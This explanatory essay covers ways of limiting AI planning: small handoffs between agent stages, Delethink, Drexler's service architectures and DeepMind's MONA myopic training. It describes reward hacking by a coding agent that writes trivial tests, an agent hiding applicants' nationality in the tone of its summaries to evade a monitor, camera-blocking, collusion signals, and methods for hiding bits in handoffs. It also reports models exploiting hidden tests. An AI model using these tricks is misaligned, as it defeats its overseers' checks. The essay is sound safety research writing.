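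Anthropic's newer coding system has a planner, a builder and an evaluator, which communicate through files. At first the builder worked in blocks of one feature each. Before each block, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, and one block had 27. The builder therefore helped set the standard for its own work, which is a risk if it has aims of its own. Anthropic asked this system and a single agent to make a program for designing retro video games. The full system cost more than 20 times as much, but its game worked, while in the single agent's version the characters didn't respond to the controls. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment, because early versions found real faults but then reasoned that the work should be approved anyway.

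Anthropic dropped much of this structure as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early when it neared its context limit, so the earlier system cleared the context between sessions. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the developer let it work in one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into feature-by-feature blocks, and the builder worked coherently on a music program for over two hours. He kept the planner and evaluator because they still improved the results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that these designs depend on assumptions about what a model can't do, and that those assumptions become outdated. A team that divides tasks for safety would have to keep dividing them even after this stopped helping performance.

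### How much a small handoff can carry

A small handoff restricts planning because separate instances have separate contexts. Suppose the instance at stage 1 has a plan that requires stage 5 to do something unusual. The instance at stage 5 never sees the reasoning behind the plan and can act on it only through what reaches it. If the handoffs are the only route, the plan can't direct stage 5 in more detail than they can carry. (The two instances might still arrive at the same plan independently, since they share weights, and no limit on handoffs would prevent that.)

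A fixed form with 5 fields and 4 permitted values for each can be filled in 4⁵ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so it carries at most 10 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Free text can carry far more. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits per token, or about 16,600 bits in a 1,000-token note. Sensible prose uses only a fraction of this, but even a small fraction is much more than 10 bits. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, says that a subordinate agent typically uses tens of thousands of tokens and sends back a report of 1,000 to 2,000.

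A ten-bit form is too small for a paragraph of instructions, and sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 13 of them. But ten bits are more than enough for a signal. Suppose one stage writes a program and the next accepts or rejects it. The first stage can get a flawed program accepted by sending a single bit that means "accept this one", if the reviewing instance will act on it. *MONA* includes an experiment on hidden signals of roughly this kind in loan applications. A small handoff therefore prevents one stage from sending another a detailed plan, but not from triggering something the second stage can already do.

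Besides being small, the handoff must leave the writer little freedom in how to fill it in. Suppose the five fields describe a change to a program: the component affected, the type of change, the test result, the risk and the urgency. The facts may settle the first three, while "low" and "moderate" are both defensible for the risk, and "normal" and "soon" for the urgency. The writer then has 2 × 2 = 4 acceptable versions to choose from, and can hide 2 bits in a form that contains nothing false. In general, if k versions of a handoff would pass inspection given the facts, the writer can hide at most log₂(k) bits, which is zero when only one version would pass.

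By this measure, a large handoff can be safer than a small one. In the million-move experiment, the position of 20 disks on three pegs takes about 32 bits to specify, but the strategy allowed only one correct next position. An instance could therefore have sent a signal only by making an error, which the vote would probably have removed. If a session could freely set 200 pass-or-fail fields in Anthropic's feature list, it could use them to send 200 bits. If a separate program set the fields from test results, the session could affect them only through the work it did. Its choice of which of the 200 features to build next could still convey up to 7.6 bits, unless the developer fixed the order.

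There are several ways to reduce the writer's freedom:

- **Measured fields.** Software fills in anything it can measure, such as test results or the names of changed files.
- **A standard order.** Ten items can appear in about 3.6 million orders, enough to hide almost 22 bits. Sorting them alphabetically removes all of these.
- **Random choice.** If two values are equally defensible, software picks one at random.
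- **A separate writer.** Another model or a person restates the handoff in different words, which disrupts codes based on wording or punctuation.

A rewritten note can still convey something through its choice of facts, so it's better for the second writer to work from the product itself and ignore the original note if possible. A second writer with the same weights might also recognise a code and preserve it. Each rewrite may lose a detail that a later stage needs, so some of the performance lost by cutting the task comes from the measures that make the cut safer.

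Code is especially hard to restrict because there are many acceptable ways to write the same program. Software can standardise the layout and delete the comments, and later stages can sometimes work from a list of functions and test results without seeing the code. Small leaks also add up if the instances can collect them somewhere, such as in notes in shared memory. One hidden bit per handoff comes to 50 bits over 50 handoffs.

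### Short runs with a long training horizon

Delethink, a method from Aghajohari and colleagues, shows how much reasoning can continue across a limited handoff. Language models normally keep all their earlier reasoning in context, so the computation needed grows roughly with the square of the reasoning's length. Delethink lets a model reason for 8,000 tokens and then clears the context. The next chunk starts with the question, the first 100 tokens of the original reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens of the previous chunk, which leaves room for 4,000 new ones. Five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers keep the first 100 tokens because they may contain planning, so a plan made at the start can carry over to every later chunk.

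The researchers trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters this way on competition mathematics. It matched or beat the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens in one context. Given more tokens than in training, the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000, while the other levelled off. The researchers estimate that training with an average of 96,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 H100-months (a month's use of one Nvidia H100 chip each) with Delethink, compared with 27 for the ordinary method.

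The handoff between chunks worked less well when there was more to remember. Larger models without Delethink training solved 7×7 crosswords about as well in chunks as with their full reasoning, but did worse on 14×14 ones, where the words already found may not fit in the text that carries over. Reducing the chunks to 2,000 tokens, with 1,000 carried over, also lowered the small model's maths scores, although training still improved them.

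Although each run in this system is short, the training horizon is long. The model gets one reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training credits that reward to every chunk, so all the chunks belong to a single episode. A chunk that only leaves a useful note for the next one gets full credit if the final answer is right. The method depends on this shared credit because it teaches the model to write what the next chunk will need.

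The same training would reinforce a hidden message if it helped to earn the reward. The researchers report no such messages, and a maths problem gives a model little incentive to hide anything. But if the model could cheat by coordinating across several chunks, training would reinforce that too. *InftyThink+* (2026), a later method for reasoning in pieces, also uses reinforcement learning, so more systems may combine short runs with joint training.

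### Bounded services and the agent they could form

The theoretical case for building AI out of modules draws heavily on Drexler's work. In 2019, he proposed that a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, could provide the same abilities as a single, highly capable agent with its own goals. Discussions of advanced AI at the time usually assumed such an agent. In Drexler's proposal, developing new services would also be a service.

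One of his examples is engineering design. One component talks to the client, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and others generate designs, simulate them and score them. People guide the process. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about a particular state of the world.

Drexler argues against treating such a collection as one big agent. A client can choose between competing services and have one criticise another's proposal. A fixed function, such as a translator that always gives the same output for the same input, can't negotiate with other components or adapt to their purposes. He also expected developers to optimise each component for cost, which would remove abilities that its task didn't require.

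Drexler's expectation about cost fits today's systems least well. In OneDayAgent, one general model plans the work, carries it out and checks the result. JR Academy points out that one model can fill both the initialiser and coding agent roles in Anthropic's design. Drexler has since adapted his proposal to language models under the name "role architectures". A general model acts as a planner, a critic or in some other role for short episodes, with set inputs and permitted actions, and people choose between the plans it produces. The restrictions then come mainly from the software around the model, because the model can perform every role.

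Drexler also puts less weight on readable handoffs than the small-handoff approach does. He accepts that people may be unable to follow the messages between models that develop a proposal, and wants them to examine the proposal before anyone acts on it. This probably reduces performance less than requiring readable handoffs would. But it lets the planning models communicate freely, so safety depends on whether the reviewers understand the plan.

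The main objection is that someone can join useful modules into one long-range agent. A short program could get the next step from a planning service, send that step to another service, store the result and repeat. Each call would be brief, but the loop could pursue a goal for years. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Critics on forums asked why people wouldn't build such an agent deliberately as soon as the services made it easy.

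Others doubt that AI will stay modular. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, questions many of his conclusions. Its author later wrote, in a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, that he expects unified systems instead. Developers might also train linked services together on a joint result, and the messages between them might then become more specialised and harder for people to read. Drexler broadly agreed that there is a spectrum between separate services and jointly trained ones. Delethink is toward the joint end, although its handoffs are still ordinary text.

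Anthropic's experience partly supports the sceptics, since its developer removed the breaks between stages once the model could work without them. But he kept the separate planner and evaluator, so some division into roles may last as long as it improves the product.

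## Training each step on its own reward

Splitting a task into stages does little to limit planning if training credits every stage with the final result, as Delethink does. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits each step only with its own reward. That alone could leave a system bad at long tasks, so the reward can include approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later.

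### Cheating in one step and in several

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the developers wouldn't want. Sometimes a single action is enough. For example, a chatbot may get a good rating for a reply that tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking takes two or more steps that work together, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a coding agent might write tests that almost any program would pass, and then write a bad program. In *MONA*, a step ends when the system receives a reward or some other response that it could react to.

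MONA only targets multi-step reward hacking, which the researchers consider more dangerous and harder to catch. An early action can weaken the check on a later one, and a long series of actions can lead to situations no person has seen, where an overseer has little except the score to judge by. In their blog post on *MONA*, the researchers add that a developer can choose steps small enough to limit what each one does, and that single-step hacks more often produce useless behaviour than harmful behaviour. These are arguments rather than measurements, and they don't hold when a single step can do great damage, such as a command that deletes a company's database.

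Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. MONA is meant to work even when the overseer doesn't recognise the hack, as long as the first step of the hack doesn't earn more reward than an honest step would.

### The three objectives

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. Call the situation at step i sᵢ, the action aᵢ, and the reward for taking that action there r(sᵢ, aᵢ). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose action at each step maximises

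r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

up to the end of the episode. γ is the discount factor, and E means the expected value, an average over everything that might happen if the system keeps following its policy. The whole expression is the expected return. Purely myopic training drops everything after the first term and maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. MONA maximises

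rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward, for what the action achieves at once, and rᴬ is the approval. In practice, a single score may cover both.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests at step 1 and a program at step 2. Thorough tests get a reward of 0.9 and lead to a program that gets 0.6. Easy tests get 0.8 and lead to a program that gets 1. With no discounting, ordinary training reinforces the easy tests, because their total reward is higher (0.8 + 1 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5). MONA reinforces the thorough tests, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8. It still uses the program's reward to train step 2, but not to train step 1.

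The overseer has to score each action on a forecast of how it will turn out. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before scoring, that outcome affects the reward. In one of the team's experiments, the hacking returned even when a frozen model finished the task to calculate approval.

Developers need to change very little in their training code. They collect complete runs as usual, split each run into one-step episodes, add approval to the reward if it isn't there already, and apply the standard update. The runs are as long as before, and the agent can still read its earlier work. It can carry out a long plan, provided each step earns approval.

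The paper proves that if approval equals the return that the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If approval equals the return that a less-than-perfect expert would go on to earn, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. It can therefore do better than a perfect imitator, which would only match the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation and measure performance by the reward that the developers specified, which may not be what they want.

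### Why the incentive disappears

The paper's main theorem is that an agent trained with MONA, when it takes an action, has an incentive to control only the situation the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later situation and reward as well, up to the end of the episode.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Some of the items are goals, meaning quantities the agent is trying to increase. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent has this kind of incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a goal. Under ordinary training, every later reward is a goal, and a path runs from the action to each one through the situations in between. Under MONA, the only goals for an action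 are the two parts of its own reward. The action still changes later situations, but no path leads from those situations to a goal.

The theorem describes what the training objective favours, but a trained system may have learned a different goal. The agent also still has an incentive to control the approval, for instance by persuading a human judge that a bad action is good. It could also learn a hack by accident. If the first step of a hack happens to look better to the overseer than any other action, training will reinforce it, and the agent can then discover the rest one step at a time. The researchers expect this to be much rarer and less dangerous than a search for hacks, but they could not prove that it won't happen.

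### Looking a few steps ahead

MONA and ordinary training are the two ends of a scale. In between, a developer can let the agent optimise over M steps and rely on approval for everything after that. If M = 3, and steps 1, 2 and 3 are the current one and the next two, the agent maximises the expected value of

rᴵ₁ + γrᴵ₂ + γ²rᴵ₃ + rᴬ₃

With M = 1, this is plain MONA. (The paper's general formula counts one more step, but its experiments use M as it is used here.)

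A discount factor only reduces the weight of later rewards, so a large enough later reward can still outweigh anything the agent could earn immediately. M-step myopia gives no direct credit for rewards beyond the horizon, though rewards within it can count in full.

Unless M = 1, rewards beyond the horizon can still influence a step indirectly. Suppose M = 2. Training credits step 1 with the rewards at steps 1 and 2, and step 2 with the rewards at steps 2 and 3. The reward at step 3 therefore affects how the agent behaves at step 2, and step 1 adapts to that behaviour. The researchers say this effect is hard to predict but probably milder than that of optimising for the whole episode.

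A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but neither is certain. The paper gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two paths at the start. In an interview, one of the researchers recalled the rewards as roughly these:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

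An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends up with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path. The most short-sighted agent does well only by luck, but the example shows that shortening the horizon does not always sacrifice performance for safety.

### A coding agent that sets its own exam

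The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In each one, both methods used the same rewards for each step. Ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps and MONA didn't, so any difference in the results comes from the horizon.

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers used this score as the approval. They wanted the setup to imitate work that developers can only partly evaluate without the agent's help, such as research or a large software project. The model was already good at such problems,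 so to leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions.

They ran each method ten times with different random seeds. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, although the agent from ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. By about 500 steps, that agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to programs that always returned the same constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests it hadn't written. The MONA agent earned less reward but did much better on the separate tests.

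However, easy tests can be correct, so it's unclear why the agent trained with MONA didn't learn to write them too. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the researchers, about this. Lindner thought that the scoring model probably gave slightly better marks to more thorough tests, even though nobody had told it to. He also expected that if both kinds of test scored equally, the agent would keep its original habits, since nothing would push it toward easy tests. The team never tested this with a scoring model that judged only correctness. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but something else had to favour thorough ones, either the scoring model's marks or the agent's original habits.

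### A loan officer that hides nationality

In the second experiment, the agent read a loan application, wrote a summary of the relevant facts, and then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary. The developers wanted it to ignore nationality, but they built the data so that using nationality would make its decisions more accurate. They labeled each applicant acceptable if income exceeded expenses, reversed 30% of these labels at random, and then made everyone now labeled acceptable Welsh and everyone else English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it 100% of the time.

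A correct decision earned the agent 1 point and a wrong one lost it 1 point, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second model read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality, however indirect. It saw everything the agent wrote, because the agent had no private space to reason in.

In five runs of each method, MONA scored close to 0.4. Ordinary training scored nearly perfectly, which should have been impossible without knowing the nationality. Yet the monitor found almost nothing wrong with either agent's summaries. To find out why, the researchers swapped the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the answer counted as correct. The ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed.

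The ordinarily trained agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. Her summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but said she had very little disposable income when it described her as English. Other negative summaries emphasized missing information, such as credit history. The message passed to the second step was a single bit, and a free-text summary can carry far more.

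This could have been a simpler trick than it seems, since a gloomy summary would make almost anyone more likely to reject an applicant. To check, the researchers gave the same summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so at that point the summaries swayed whoever read them. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had adapted to each other. MONA blocks both tricks by giving the summary no credit for the decision.

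MONA does reward the second step for using any clue to nationality that slips into a summary by chance. Lindner conceded in the interview with Filan that harder training, or a model better at picking up clues, might bring the problem back. He thought this was more likely when the clue was a single bit than when it was a complicated message. This gives developers a reason to limit what the first step can pass to the second, as well as the training horizon.

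In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so training rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same, and the ordinarily trained agent still hid nationality in its tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it learned to convey it through tone first. A model can therefore learn to hide information without a monitor penalizing it. A reward that depends on the information, combined with a habit of not mentioning it, may be enough.

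### A camera that the agent can block

Both language-model experiments had only two steps, so the team studied longer horizons in a simple simulated world based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid and can push two boxes. It earns a reward of 1 for each box pushed into a hole in the corner and loses 0.01 for each move. The developers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

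The researchers based approval on how much reward a well-behaved agent would go on to earn from each situation. A well-behaved agent wouldn't take advantage of a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

The team varied the horizon from 1 step to 50, the maximum length of an episode. With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took only a few moves and eventually from all of them. The agent's behavior changed when the horizon was long enough to connect the first move of the hack to the reward it earned.

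The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task properly, but the horizon at which it began to cheat barely changed, so a narrower safe range of horizons remained. Lindner put this range at roughly 5 to 15 steps in one case and said the errors did less damage than he had expected. Random errors are probably the easiest kind to cope with, since they don't consistently favour the first move of a hack. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it cheated less than with very unreliable approval.

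The contrast was just as clear when the researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the team's released result files. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from the original runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

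To check whether MONA works only when the agent never comes across the hack, the team started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained out the habit and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach an untrained agent.

A fourth environment showed no useful difference between MONA and ordinary training. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to have the higher price limit in half of them. Both could have gained by taking turns to win for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach this kind of collusion and MONA to prevent it, because MONA trained the agents on one auction at a time. Under MONA, the agents bid up to their limits. Under ordinary training, they ended up doing the same after trying several ways to collude. In one of these, an opening bid of 0.0001 signalled a high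 limit and 0.01 signalled a low one. The researchers attribute the result to the training set-up, which had to update two agents over much longer episodes. It is therefore still unclear whether MONA prevents different agents from colluding.

### Choosing the size of a step

MONA doesn't target cheating within a step, so a developer's most important decision may be how much work counts as one step. A step could be a single click, a reply to a user or an hour of programming. If an hour-long step contains 300 commands and earns one reward at the end, training credits that reward to all 300. The model has as much incentive to use a hack that fits within the hour as it would under ordinary training.

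*MONA* says that a step must be short enough for the overseer to judge all of it accurately, and too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Within those limits, longer steps are better, because they give the agent more freedom to find good methods and take less of the overseer's time. Lindner, talking to Filan, recommended choosing the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, a developer might stop a research agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

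The two limits can differ greatly. A reviewer might be able to judge a 200-line change to a program but not a 5,000-line one, which would limit each step to about one small change. If the agent can also publish its changes to a live banking service, a single command could do serious damage, and no step can be shorter than a single command. The developer then has to remove that permission or have a person confirm the command before it runs.

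The camera experiment suggests that a step can safely be longer when the hack takes more moves. In one version, the agent needed up to three partly transparent boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before cheating appeared. But the researchers knew exactly how many moves the hack took, and a developer with a real system usually won't. A more capable model may also find a shorter hack. A long step may be safe for a weak model, but nobody knows how short a step would have to be for a model far more capable than people.

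Lindner recommends thinking through what the model could do on each timescale and testing how well the overseer judges work of each length. One way to test this is to plant known faults in work that takes ten minutes, an hour or a day, and see at what length reviewers start to miss them. Planted faults are probably easier to find than ones a capable model has tried to hide, so each step should be much shorter than the length at which reviewers start to miss planted faults.

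### What MONA leaves in place

The coding agent sometimes found a single-step hack, writing a program with a special case for every test that returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary training than under MONA, for reasons that aren't clear. But MONA isn't meant to fix it, and the team relied on the length penalty to discourage it. Other single-step hacks include sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, and persuasive but misleading arguments for an action. Such arguments become a bigger risk if the developer lets the agent explain itself before the overseer gives approval.

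MONA also doesn't reliably remove long-term aims that a model may have picked up elsewhere, such as from the text it was first trained on or from a personality its developers gave it. The blog post on *MONA* describes an agent that thinks about its own situation and picks an action that commits its later steps to its own goals. MONA doesn't reward the agent for this, but it doesn't penalize the agent either if the action looks as good to the overseer as the alternatives.

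The agent that had to unlearn camera-blocking is only weak evidence on this point. Training could correct that hack because its opening moves scored worse than the intended moves, but training can't correct an aim that never lowers the agent's reward. Even if MONA does shape a system's goals, it might produce a system that seeks only the return on its current action. It is a further question whether separate instances of such a system would cooperate.

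### Human feedback and the advice against using MONA

Many chatbots already learn in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that score well. Developers typically optimise one reply at a time, and people often judge a reply partly by how useful they expect it to be later. Lindner told Filan that the method, as currently practised, "is kind of MONA already". It doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a single reply can score well by telling people what they want to hear.

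MONA extends this approach to agents that take many actions. It also allows a horizon of several steps and an automatic reward alongside the approval, such as whether a program runs. Training an agent on the outcome of a whole task departs from MONA, even if every message also gets a rating. Researchers call such ratings process supervision, and in recent work the term usually means adding the ratings together over the task. The ordinary training added them together this way in all three experiments, and the agents still cheated.

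The researchers advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA. An agent that can learn only what its overseer understands will miss some excellent strategies. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer probably would not have rewarded it. MONA does protect against multi-step hacks, but these did little harm at the time. Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on the project, wrote in a comment on the *MONA* post that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet, "and so you probably don't want to use MONA". The paper recommends increasing monitoring before turning to MONA.

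It makes an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures, because training against a monitor can teach a system to evade it. Suppose a company trains an agent to make money, the agent starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches it. If ordinary training penalises the agent whenever the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the code so the scanner can't recognise it. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless doing so looks useful to the overseer. This is true even if the overseer hasn't thought of this trick.

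Recent evidence has weakened the claim that reward hacking does little harm. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that typical exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. For more than two months, OpenAI models in training used an internal software system to pass messages to one another, and later gained administrator control of it. In both cases, the benefit of the early actions came only later, a pattern MONA is designed not to reward.

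Even so, no laboratory appears to have announced that it trains a released model with MONA. Google DeepMind (2025) presented it in April as research into making long-term planning understandable to people. Shah wrote under the blog post that the core team had moved on to other things and hoped others would try MONA on more realistic tasks. Rogero's discussion of remedies does not include myopic training. It covers tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and telling models during training that hacking is acceptable, so that they don't learn it as disobedience.

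## Supplying foresight through approval

An agent trained with MONA gets credit for only one step at a time, so any longer view has to come from the overseer. This idea goes back to at least 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an approval-directed agent as an alternative to an agent that pursues a goal. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates before each action how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate every option if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist.

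Christiano acknowledged that the main drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In return, he expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and somebody will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would correct it if they knew.

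The way Hugh assigns ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. For example, he could give 1 to crossing a sound bridge or avoiding an unsound one, 0.999 to an unnecessary detour, and 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

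### Six ways to build approval

*MONA* lists six ways to produce the approval score, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They differ mainly in how much the score depends on what happens after the action.

| How the overseer scores an action | How an unwanted strategy can get in |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves from there | The overseer misjudges the action itself |
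| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer is wrong about why the action is useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a high reward but doesn't reveal that a hack will earn it |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The action nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
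| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Has the agent finish the task for real and uses the result | Every hack that ordinary training would reward earns approval |

An overseer who only approves of steps toward their own way of finishing the task will reject many good plans that they couldn't carry out. Recognising a good plan takes less skill than coming up with one, so the researchers expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on with the task. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

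The risk increases when the overseer asks somebody else to predict the reward. Traders in a prediction market make money by predicting the reward correctly and have no reason to explain how the agent will earn it. In the loan experiment, where the agent hid applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries, traders might notice the tone and bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing it contained a hidden message.

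In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed showing people a simulated outcome before they rate a chatbot's advice, so that they don't reward sycophancy. Showing overseers the results could help with this single-step hack, but it makes multi-step hacks possible again. The MONA team prefers to have overseers give approval without seeing the results and to deal with sycophancy by other means.

An agent might also interfere with the rating itself, for example by corrupting the software that records it. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed decoupled approval to remove the benefit of such tampering. The agent picks two actions independently, carries out one, and asks the overseer to rate the other. If the action it carries out inflates the rating, the credit goes to the other action, so training doesn't systematically favour tampering.

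### Steering a frozen model

If a separate model finishes the task, the agent can't coordinate with its own later steps, so this setup might seem safe. *MONA* tested it on the loan applications by giving each of the agent's summaries to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed. The frozen model accepted or rejected the applicant, and its decision determined the summary's approval.

The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the results changed too. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but the score for each step now included the outcome of the next.

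Training reinforced whatever tone led to the right decision. This only required the frozen model to react predictably to tone, not to cooperate. People also react predictably to tone, so the same thing could happen if a manager finished each job from an agent's notes and then scored the notes on the result.

An overseer who never sees an action's results can still let them influence approval by predicting them. Filan suggested to Lindner that the danger comes from overseers who know a moderate amount. An overseer who doesn't realise that an action will lead to a high reward has no special reason to approve of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will disapprove. But an overseer who foresees the reward without seeing how the agent will earn it may approve of the first step of a hack. Lindner agreed, but thought few people would be able to predict an outcome so well while understanding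 so poorly how it comes about.

Filan's example of an agent that sets up a company makes this seem less rare. The overseer can tell that the company will pursue its target, but not how. A ban on delegating would be hard to apply, since asking a friend for help is also delegation. Lindner said he had no general solution. Overseers can at least withhold approval when they can't explain how an action will help, even if they are confident that it will.

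### Learned approval in the camera experiment

People can't score millions of actions themselves, so a developer would probably train a model to predict their approval. Heath tried a simple version of this in the camera experiment, where the agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. Heath first reproduced the original version without a neural network, then built a set of alternative approval scores for the neural network version.

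Heath replaced the exact approval of the original experiment with two classifiers trained on sampled moves. One predicted the chance that the agent would end up behaving as intended, and the other the chance that it would cheat. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with a 60% chance of leading to the intended behaviour and a 10% chance of leading to cheating would score 0.5.

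The best run with learned approval never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath varied the amount of data and tried horizons of one and four steps, and none of the learned-approval runs returned to frequent cheating.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, as Heath acknowledges. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one random seed. Its average score was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 an agent would get by wandering around for all 50 moves. The agent rarely got even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat by putting in two.

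Another drawback of Heath's method is that someone has to label examples of cheating to train the classifier that predicts it, whereas MONA is meant to work against hacks that nobody recognises.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Five years before MONA, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make agents much harder to train without clearly making them safer. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, replied in the comments. Both thought myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic cognition, so they mostly argued about incentives.

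Ngo pointed out that anyone who can give perfect approval can also give a perfect reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Then define the reward as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is the highest approval available for any action at the next step. An ordinary agent that maximises its return under this reward will rank actions exactly as M does. For example, suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best approval available at the next step is 4, and γ is 0.9. The reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Adding the discounted value of the next step, 3.6, gives a return of 5, which is the original approval.

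Shah accepted the conversion but saw no reason to make it, because approval already gives the agent the value of each action, which an agent trained on the equivalent reward has to work out again. His main argument was that an agent maximising a slightly wrong reward over a long period may find that the best strategy is disastrous, whereas he thought small errors in approval were unlikely to encourage a disaster. He gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each move would not have approved of the circling.

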